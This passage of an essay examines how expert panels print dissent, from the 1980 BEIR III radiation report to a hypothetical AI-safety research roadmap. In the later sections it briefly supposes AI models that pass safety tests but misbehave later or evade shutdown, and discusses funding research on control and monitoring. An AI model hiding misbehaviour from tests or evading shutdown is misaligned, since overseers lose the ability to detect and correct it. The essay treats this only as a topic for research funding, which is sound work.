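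The chairman, Edward Radford, presented a first version to the press in May 1979. It used the linear curve for every cancer except leukaemia. Harald Rossi, a committee member who preferred the quadratic curve, then presented a much lower estimate, and Radford challenged him to a public debate. Philip Handler, the Academy's president, was watching from the back of the room. He told Knudson (1980), a reporter for the Baltimore Sun, that the scene "persuaded me that we didn't have a report".

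Handler stopped distributing the document and appointed seven members to rewrite the cancer section, leaving out both Radford and Rossi. According to Albert Hilberg, the committee's staff scientist, the seven were also stuck between the two curves until Jacob Fabrikant asked whether there was a middle ground. They settled on the linear-quadratic curve, which roughly halved the previous year's estimates.

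The final version, the National Research Council's *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980), includes estimates from all three curves but presents the middle one as preferred. Radford's dissent is 28 pages long and Rossi's is six. The Academy printed both without reviewing or editing them, and took no responsibility for their contents. The dissents came from the scientists themselves, unlike the reservations that governments attached to the 2008 farming assessment.

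Radford thought the new estimates were too low and Rossi thought they were too high, but both objected that the rewriters had used leukaemia results to shape the curve for solid cancers, such as those of the breast and lung. Radford saw no biological reason for this, because leukaemia often involves characteristic chromosome damage that researchers hadn't found in solid tumours. He wrote that "the leukemia tail is still wagging the radiogenic cancer dog." Rossi complained that using the leukaemia results introduced a linear term into data that showed none. Edward Webster, one of the seven rewriters, called an adjustment of this kind arbitrary in added comments, which were not a dissent. He calculated that the preferred estimates would have been about a third as large without it.

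This example is the best case for printing dissent, because people who read only the summary would have learned that the committee preferred the middle curve, but not that experts on both sides and one of the rewriters distrusted how the committee had drawn it.

The dissents still didn't show how the rest of the committee was divided. In a covering letter, Handler wrote that "many" members favoured the middle curve and "others" the linear or quadratic one. Radford wrote that the subcommittee on cancer had voted for the linear curve in October 1977 and never reversed it. The subcommittee reviewed the new text only by post, and few members replied. Handler, however, told Knudson that within three months of the press conference Rossi's supposed minority view was really the majority view. A published vote on the three curves would have shown how many members favoured each.

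### What later committees concluded

The series next returned to X-rays and gamma rays in the National Research Council's *Health Effects of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1990). BEIR III had relied on estimates of the bomb survivors' radiation doses that turned out to need extensive revision, so a new report was necessary. Using the new doses and eleven more years of data on deaths, the committee estimated a considerably higher cancer risk.

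Another committee concluded that most of the evidence supported a linear curve with no safe dose, according to the National Academies' *Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation May Cause Harm* (2005). The committee kept a linear-quadratic curve for leukaemia. Its conclusions are close to Radford's position, although it divided its low-dose estimates for solid cancers by 1.5.

Radford was partly lucky, since nobody in 1980 knew how much the estimates of the survivors' doses would change. Rossi's dissent has held up less well, but it was worth printing because the data at the time couldn't rule out the quadratic curve.

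The dispute still affects policy. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to stop requiring nuclear operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle based on the linear model (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). The commission was still preparing to drop the requirement in late August, after a push by President Trump (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*).

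### How often do committees print dissent?

Printed dissents seem to be rare. Dang reports that the NIH consensus conferences produced more than 160 statements but only three minority reports. A panel of committed specialists would probably disagree more often than NIH's neutral panels.

The National Academy of Sciences and its sister bodies, now called the National Academies, have printed other dissents. The Academy's *Responsible Science* (1992), for example, ends with a minority statement arguing that the committee's failure to agree on a definition of scientific misconduct undermined one of its main goals.

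Under their current principles, the National Academies seek a range of perspectives on each committee and send every draft to anonymous reviewers. The principles don't mention dissent. In separate guidelines, the Academies ask reviewers whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. Drafts and reviews stay confidential even after publication, so if a report contains no dissent, an outsider can't tell whether everyone agreed or someone gave way.

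A US commission on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, set explicit rules for dissent in *Guidelines for Dissenting Report(s)*. Any voting member could attach a dissent to the final report, giving their name, affiliation and reasons for voting against a particular recommendation. Each dissent could be no longer than one page, however many members signed it.

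A rule that makes dissent routine also makes it less useful as a threat. Suppose nine of ten panellists want governments to make research on detecting hidden misbehaviour in AI models the largest item in their safety budgets. The tenth threatens to publish a dissent unless the report says only that governments "may wish to consider" such research. If a dissent would be major news, the nine might give in, and readers would get a vague sentence signed by all ten. If most chapters carry a page of dissent anyway, the nine can keep their recommendation and give the tenth a page to disagree with it.

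The prospect of a dissent can also improve a report. Dang cites the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who expects this prospect to stop committees from overstating or understating their uncertainty. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a former Supreme Court justice, found that an impressive dissent was the best way to make a majority opinion's author refine it. The effect depends on whether the majority changes its text because the objection is good or because publishing the objection would be embarrassing.

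### How can an honest dissent mislead?

Even a careful dissent can mislead people once journalists quote it. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff studied a sample of 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural, although far more climate scientists held the first view.

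Printing the number of experts on each side may not be enough to keep quoted dissent from misleading readers. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler showed everyone a full count of how a panel of experts had divided on several questions, and showed some people a comment from one expert on each side as well. Those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less, and were worse at telling the questions with a strong consensus from those without one. Where there was a strong consensus, they were also less likely to think it was strong enough to guide government policy.

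The comments were short, and officials may read a long report more carefully. Still, the results suggest that a count alone won't stop two quotations of equal length from looking like an even split. A roadmap could reduce the problem by giving the majority's reasons in full before a shorter dissent, though the dissenters might reasonably object when the panel is split six to four.

How a report presents disagreement also affects how readers respond. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty and found that messages about experts disagreeing tended to have negative effects on audiences, such as lowering their trust. Messages that gave a range around a figure generally did no harm. But a chair who replaced a dispute with a range to avoid those effects would hide how many experts took each side. Lower trust is also sometimes justified, as it was for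 readers of BEIR III, whose dissents gave them good reason to trust its preferred estimate less.

Some people create doubt on purpose. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how tobacco companies funded scientists and asked journalists to report both sides of the debate about smoking. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in 1969. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, ran a research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds and helped to found an institute that disputed the evidence on global warming. A scientist's reputation in one field could lend weight to their doubts about others.

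### A dissent chosen by its sponsor

In 2025 the US Department of Energy published what looked like a minority report on climate change. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had hand-picked its five authors shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next national climate assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The five argued that greenhouse gases probably affect the climate less severely than many scientists believe. The EPA used their work to support repealing its finding that these gases endanger public health.

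More than 85 scientists replied with a review of over 400 pages, accusing the five of selecting and misrepresenting evidence. That September, a committee of the National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute".

Two environmental groups sued over how the department had worked. US law requires such advisory committees to have balanced viewpoints and hold public meetings (S&P Global, *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal*, 2025). The five had met in secret at least 18 times. By December the government had stopped contesting the claim that it had broken transparency laws (Clark, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*, 2025), and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that it had acted unlawfully. A lawyer for one of the groups told the journalist Lisa Friedman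 that internal emails showed political appointees passing instructions to the authors.

The ruling was about procedure, so it doesn't show that the five were wrong about the climate. But how the group was formed limits what readers can learn from its members' agreement. Radford and Rossi sat on a committee the Academy had chosen for expertise and balance, and they argued with each other for two years before they dissented. Wright's group had nobody to represent the view most climate scientists hold. Its report shows that five scientists were willing to defend a position, which readers could have learned from their earlier work.

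An organiser can also produce unanimity by leaving sceptics out, and readers should trust such unanimity no more than hand-picked dissent. Whether a document records agreement or dissent, readers need to know who chose the authors and whether that person already knew their views.

### Which dissents deserve space?

A panel can't print every objection, so it needs a way to choose. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015) propose a test for harmful dissent. Roughly, dissent is harmful when it breaks established research standards and protects producers from costs while leaving the public at risk if the dissenters are wrong.

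Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that any such test is reliable. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), they argue that motives are hard to establish, that scientists disagree about the standards themselves, and that a rule strict enough to exclude bad dissent will also exclude some good dissent. They would rather address what makes dissent harmful, such as low trust in scientists and the belief that governments can't act until the science is settled.

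This is a strong argument against using a checklist to ban dissent. A panel could instead use one mainly to decide what information to print with a dissent. Five criteria seem plausible, though some are more useful than others.

A test of relevant expertise would have counted against Seitz on smoking, but not against Wright's group, which included experienced climate researchers. It is also the wrong test for a dispute about values, because someone doesn't need to have trained a model to argue that a roadmap should give more weight to people AI is harming now.

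The most useful criterion is probably whether a dissent engages with the evidence. Radford and Rossi worked with much the same data as the majority and identified the step they rejected. A panel could ask every dissenter to name the sentence they dispute, explain what is wrong with it and say what evidence would change their mind. An editor can check whether a dissent meets these requirements without deciding who is right.

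A report can easily state how many people hold a dissenting view. Webster's comments in BEIR III name two colleagues who supported them, one with an addition. Koehler's results show that such a count isn't enough, but without it readers have to guess the number.

Disclosing interests matters for the majority too. The National Academies print authors' conflicts of interest in their reports, according to The Scientist's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. But the blog post *National Academy of Sciences scandal and the concept of countervailing power* (2021) quotes a press investigation of a committee on wasted medicines. One member had received $1.4 million for serving on a drug company's board in 2019, and another had consulted for at least 11 drug companies. The Academies answered that neither member had a current conflict during the study. A rule covering the previous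 few years would have informed readers better.

BEIR III didn't meet the last criterion, a reply from the majority. Rossi wrote that the committee had given no substantive reasons for rejecting his analysis of the Japanese data, and readers had no answer to compare with this complaint. A reply is especially important if nobody reviews or edits the dissent, because it lets the majority correct any mistakes.

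### Two views of AI risk

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is among the best-known sceptics about AI catastrophe. He argues that language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence requires. He also argues that engineers can build safe objectives into the systems that eventually replace language models. At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They want an international halt to its development.

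Suppose a panel included someone with each view, and both wanted to dissent from its roadmap:

| Criterion | LeCun's view | Yudkowsky and Soares's view |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant expertise | Decades of research on neural networks | Many years of theoretical work on AI risk, but little experience of building leading models |
| Engagement with the evidence | Should explain how far results such as the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis count against it | Should say which results from today's weaker systems would make catastrophe less likely |
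| Number of holders | The panel would have to ask its members | The panel would have to ask its members |
| Interests to disclose | LeCun worked for Meta and then founded a company to develop an alternative to language models | The authors work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which depends on donations |
| Reply from the majority | Could argue that language models may become dangerous without understanding the physical world as people do | Could argue that developers may learn from failures in weaker systems |

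Both views meet the criteria well enough to deserve a page, provided their holders answer the questions in the second row, which would be hard for either side. A sceptic could point out that mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, so success there may not carry over to running a company or a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence about a strong one. That may be true, but they would then need to name other evidence that could change their minds.

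Surveys can show roughly how common such views are outside the panel. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Near-certainty of extinction is far from the typical view, but the worry is common, so it would also mislead readers to present LeCun's view as the mainstream answer to a fringe fear.

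Printing exactly one dissent from each end can also mislead readers, by making the position in the middle look sensible. In the covering letter to BEIR III, Handler cited the "polarity" of Radford and Rossi to show how far scientists disagreed, which made the middle curve look like the moderate choice. But both men had attacked the way the committee drew that curve, and later committees moved towards one of the extremes. In an AI roadmap, a page from LeCun and a page from Yudkowsky and Soares could make the invented panel's average of 20.5% look just as sensible.

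## How can one roadmap guide people who still disagree?

Even if a panel prints every serious dissent fairly, a funder still has to divide the money. The experts can help before they settle their dispute, because people often want the same thing for different reasons.

### Agreeing on an action but not on the reason

People can agree on what to do without agreeing on why, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, two judges may hold opposite theories of the constitution and still agree on who should win a case. Jacques Maritain, a philosopher who took part in the discussions behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, described people with violently opposed ideologies who accepted the same list of rights, as long as nobody asked them why.

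In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy, where researchers seemed to be dividing into those who worry about present harms and those who worry about later ones. Both groups could support measures against AI-generated disinformation, for example. Stix and Maas think the idea suits disputes that are unlikely to be settled soon but where a practical decision can't wait.

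They argue in part that researchers influence governments more when they present a united front. The 1956 geneticists had a similar motive for hiding their differences. But a roadmap based on an incompletely theorized agreement can include each camp's reasons beside the recommendation they share, so it doesn't have to hide the disagreement.

In a joint article in Asterisk, the two camps behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* reach several agreements of this kind. Both want more research on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models, on interpretability, and on supervising AI systems whose work people struggle to check. They also want ways of controlling AI that would work even if its values were wrong, but they disagree about whether such controls would hold against superhuman AI.

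The two camps could therefore sign the same request for research on control today and disagree about it later. If AI began to outperform the best human experts, the first camp would probably want to move the money to research on making AI share human values, while the second might want to spend more on control. Strong evidence that an AI system is safe could also divide them. Both camps now oppose letting AI run critical systems such as nuclear weapons, but *AI 2027* says in a footnote that handing over important decisions may make sense once developers have rigorously shown that an AI system is safe.

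Stix and Maas warn that these agreements can be "brittle", since people who skip the underlying argument may not know where their agreement stops. A roadmap could help by stating what would lead each camp to withdraw its support. Circumstances are already changing, as leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, according to Bengio and colleagues.

These agreements have two other drawbacks. An early deal on one policy may end a discussion that would have led both camps to a better one, so Stix and Maas regard the agreements as a stopgap. Vague wording can also hide disagreement, so the camps need to agree on something as specific as a promise to certify AI products that pass three named tests.

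### Shared projects and portfolios

The simplest way to set priorities during a dispute is to fund research that every camp values. Bengio and colleagues note that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the use of AI agents, so research on confining and monitoring agents should appeal both to people who want faster adoption and to people who fear losing control. But under this approach, a project that only one camp values gets no funding, even if that camp is right. Projects with broad support may also need public money least, since companies that sell agents, for example, already have a reason to make them reliable.

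Another option is a portfolio, in which each camp gets a share of the budget for the research it thinks best. This protects the funder against backing the wrong theory, but somebody has to set the shares. Equal shares give small groups a reason to declare themselves separate camps, but if shares depend on how many panel members each camp has, whoever picks the panel largely decides how the budget is divided.

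These approaches can conflict. Suppose a funder can afford two of three projects, all of which cost the same. Project X would detect hidden misbehaviour in AI models, Y would reduce harms that AI is causing now, and Z would improve the monitoring of AI agents. Two camps score each project, and adding the scores gives the value of each pair:

| | X | Y | Z | X and Y | X and Z | Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
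| Camp one | 9 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| Camp two | 1 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Lower of the two | 1 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 7 |

A funder who maximises the total score will choose Z with either X or Y. That pair scores 22, with 15 for one camp and 7 for the other. A funder who wants to protect the worse-off camp will choose X and Y, which score 20 in total but give each camp 10. This leaves out Z, the only project both camps rate highly.

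If the funder can pay for part of a project, a better option is to fund all of Z and half each of X and Y. Each camp then gets 6 + 4.5 + 0.5 = 11, and the total is still 22. This works only if half a project produces half the benefit, which is plausible for a grant programme but not for a single large experiment.

The example also assumes that a 9 means the same to both camps, that the benefits of two projects simply add up, that the camps deserve equal weight whatever their size, and that they report their scores honestly. The last assumption is the weakest. Camp one can secure X and Z by doubling all its scores if the funder maximises the total, or by halving them if the funder protects the worse-off camp, because camp one then looks worse off.

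Giving each camp 16 points to distribute, the total each used here, would stop these tricks. But camp one could still move its single point from Y to X, which would break the tie in favour of X and Z.

### Paying for the answer

A funder can also pay for research because its result would show which camp is right. In *Value of Information*, Minelli and Baio (2015) complain that medical research priorities mostly come from subjective consensus among experts and other interested parties. This process tends to lack transparency and may give special interests too much influence. They recommend estimating how much research would improve a decision by reducing the uncertainty behind it.

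Suppose a funder has one large grant to give. Research on detecting hidden misbehaviour would be worth 100 units if today's safety tests miss dangerous behaviour, and nothing if the tests catch it. Research on present harms would be worth 40 units either way. If the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that the tests miss dangerous behaviour, detection research is the better choice, because its expected value is 50 units.

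Now suppose an experiment could reveal the answer before the funder decides. Half the time the funder would choose detection research and get 100 units, and half the time the funder would choose present harms and get 40. The average is 70, so the experiment is worth up to 70 − 50 = 20 units. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* defines it with a formula that, for a limited number of possibilities, comes to:

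value = Σₛ p(s) × maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) × u(a, s)

p(s) is the probability of possibility s, and u(a, s) is the benefit of action a if s is true. The first term is the average benefit of choosing after learning the answer, and the second is the benefit of the best choice made without knowing the answer.

Real experiments are less reliable. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* uses the term "expected value of sample information" for the benefit of collecting a particular set of data. If the experiment gives the right answer 80% of the time, it is worth 10 units to the undecided funder. The two halves of the invented ten-expert panel would value it differently. Suppose one half puts the chance that tests miss dangerous behaviour at 10%, and the other half puts it at 90%:

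| Chance that tests miss dangerous behaviour | Best choice now | Value of a perfect experiment | Value of an 80% reliable experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Present harms | 6 | 0 |
| 50% | Detection | 20 | 10 |
| 90% | Detection | 4 | 0 |

By their own estimates, neither half should pay anything for the 80% reliable experiment. A surprising result would move the first half's estimate from 10% to about 31%, or the second half's from 90% to about 69%. Neither change is large enough to alter which research that half prefers. The funder, who is unsure, would change the grant depending on the result. So a panel could honestly give a low rating to an experiment that its funder should pay for. Funders should probably calculate an experiment's value from their own uncertainty, using the experts' reasons as evidence, instead of asking the experts how useful it would be.

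In the eight-week debate about AI catastrophe, even the best cruxes were expected to close little of the gap between the two sides. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if a single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. But a result can be useful without bringing them together, as long as it changes where the money goes.

Conservationists have used this kind of analysis for a dispute with far more than two sides. Whooping cranes reintroduced in eastern North America were producing hardly any young, and there were several dozen possible explanations. In *Which uncertainty?* (Runge, Converse and Lyons, 2011), an expert panel listed the explanations, gave each a weight, and predicted how the cranes would respond to each management strategy if each explanation were true. The analysis identified a preferred strategy and how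 much managers could learn from each strategy. AI researchers could do a similar analysis, but they couldn't check predictions about catastrophes the way crane managers can check theirs, by counting chicks every year.

Finding good questions also takes work. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to build "conditional trees", simplified networks of events that would make human extinction from AI more or less likely. Questions from these interviews that were due to be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Only eight superforecasters supplied the estimates, so the true advantage could be quite different.

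Experiments also can't settle disputes about values. If the camps disagree about the 100 and the 40, they may need a portfolio instead.

### Advice that depends on what the reader believes

In the same calculation, detection research is worth 100 units multiplied by the chance that tests miss dangerous behaviour, so it beats the 40 units from present-harms research when that chance is above 40%. Both halves of the panel could therefore advise funders who put the chance above 40% to choose detection research, and those who put it lower to choose present-harms research. The experts would need to agree on the values of 100 and 40 units, but not on the probability.

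A recommendation can also depend on an event, such as an independent evaluator finding that an AI system can evade shutdown. A minister can use this more easily than a recommendation that depends on a probability, but the panel would have to say in advance who decides whether the event has happened.

In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) propose organising official assessments around such alternatives. They describe researchers as mapmakers and politicians as navigators. In their model, researchers and the people affected first define the problem together. The researchers then work out several "pathways", each a set of goals and the policies for reaching them. They state the value judgments and uncertainties behind each pathway and trace its practical consequences, including side effects. After a public debate and a political decision, researchers study the effects of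 the chosen policy and revise the map.

The side effects may show that a goal needs revising. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, and the cheapest policies rely heavily on fuel from crops. Growing those crops could raise food prices, and clearing land for them could release greenhouse gases. The government might then add food security to its goals, or reconsider the 2°C limit itself. In AI safety, a pathway that relies on outside testers having full access to powerful models might similarly increase the risk that someone steals the models.

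In this model, experts don't need to agree on which pathway is best. Any consensus is only about whether the analysis of each pathway is consistent and scientifically sound. A map may also show that pathways based on different values share some actions. Those actions are where to look for incompletely theorized agreements, in which people support the same action for different reasons.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch acknowledge that whoever chooses the pathways has a great deal of power. They propose involving policymakers and other interested groups in the choice and making sure that the pathways reflect the main political positions. For example, an AI roadmap with only two pathways, one for rapid progress and one for slow progress, would leave out people whose main concern is who controls the technology.

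A more serious objection is that decision-makers may ignore the map. Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that some policymakers already have a favourite option and don't want anyone to challenge it, and that many governments don't want researchers to evaluate their policies. They reply that politicians and the public don't yet know enough about the options, and that at least some people are willing to learn. They add that nobody can properly compare proposals from different studies without common measures and definitions.

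The second half of the reply is stronger, because the first rests on what they call an assumption. They report that the IPCC's working group on limiting climate change, which Edenhofer co-chaired, already followed the model to some extent. In its 2014 report, the group compared different levels of ambition instead of recommending one. But governments cut the charts of emissions by income group from that report's summary. A research funder who paid for a map and has no policy to defend may be more willing than governments to use it.

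### A procedure and a sample entry

A panel could combine the best parts of the methods in five steps:

1. **Private ratings.** Before any discussion, each expert rates the importance and tractability of every research area and gives reasons. They can also answer "outside my knowledge" or add a missing area. The organisers keep these first answers, so that readers can later see who moved.
2. **Full distributions.** Experts give probabilities for the main factual questions, and the panel publishes all the answers instead of an average. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* discusses why verbal descriptions of uncertainty aren't enough, and notes that on some topics nobody has the knowledge to make informed predictions. Experts should therefore be able to answer that a question has no meaningful number, as James Neel wanted to in 1956.
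3. **Joint statements of the main disputes.** For the two or three disputes that affect the most money, people from each side write a short statement together. They say whether they disagree about facts, values, definitions or scope, and which result would change their advice.
4. **An accountable editor.** One named person drafts the roadmap, explains the rule for choosing priorities, and publishes the comments with replies.
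5. **Dissent with a reply.** Anyone on the panel can dispute a particular recommendation under their own name, and the majority answers.

The panel would then repeat the ratings regularly. Saeri and colleagues suggest tracking how experts' judgments change as AI improves. For the invented panel, the finished entry on detection research might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
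| Recommendation | Governments should spend $20 million over two years on finding out whether AI models that pass safety tests misbehave later. |
| Support | Eight of ten experts are in favour and two are against. Five of the eight would make this the largest item in the budget. |
| Chance that today's tests miss dangerous behaviour | Five experts say about 10% and five say about 90%. |
| Reasons for support | Five experts expect to find hidden misbehaviour and want to be able to catch it. Three expect the tests to hold up and want evidence that they do. |
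| Where the agreement ends | If the first studies find nothing, the three would stop the funding and the five would pay for harder tests. |
| Conditional advice | Make this the largest item if you put the chance that tests miss dangerous behaviour above 40%. |
| Dissent by experts A and B | Developers will do this research anyway, so public money should go where companies won't spend it. Evidence that developers were cutting such research would change our minds. |
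| Majority's reply | Developers may do the research but keep bad results private. Public funding would let outsiders check their tests. |
| Review | After one year, or within 30 days if an independent evaluator finds hidden misbehaviour in a released model. |
| Editor | A named person, with a link to all comments and replies. |

Readers can see from this entry that eight experts support the research for two incompatible reasons, and that they may stop agreeing once the first results come in. The entry is much longer than "experts agree that detection research is a priority", so a panel would probably write only its ten or so most expensive recommendations this way.

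Researchers have tested some of the steps separately:

| Step | What the evidence covers | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Private ratings with reasons | Often improve forecasts on questions with known answers | Whether they lead to better choices of research |
| Full distributions | Hundreds of AI experts have been able to supply them | Whether funders use them well |
| Joint statements | Opponents have completed them on AI risk and in psychology | Whether they improve a budget |
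| Accountable editor | The IPCC publishes comments and replies | Whether this makes a report more accurate or fair |
| Dissent with a reply | Short opposing comments can make readers underestimate agreement | Whether a reply corrects the mistake |

Nobody appears to have tested the five steps together, but a trial would be fairly cheap. Organisers could use one panel's answers to write two roadmaps, one conventional and one with entries like the sample. They could then give each version to a random half of a group of officials, ask the officials to divide an imaginary budget, and check whether they could say which experts disagreed and why.
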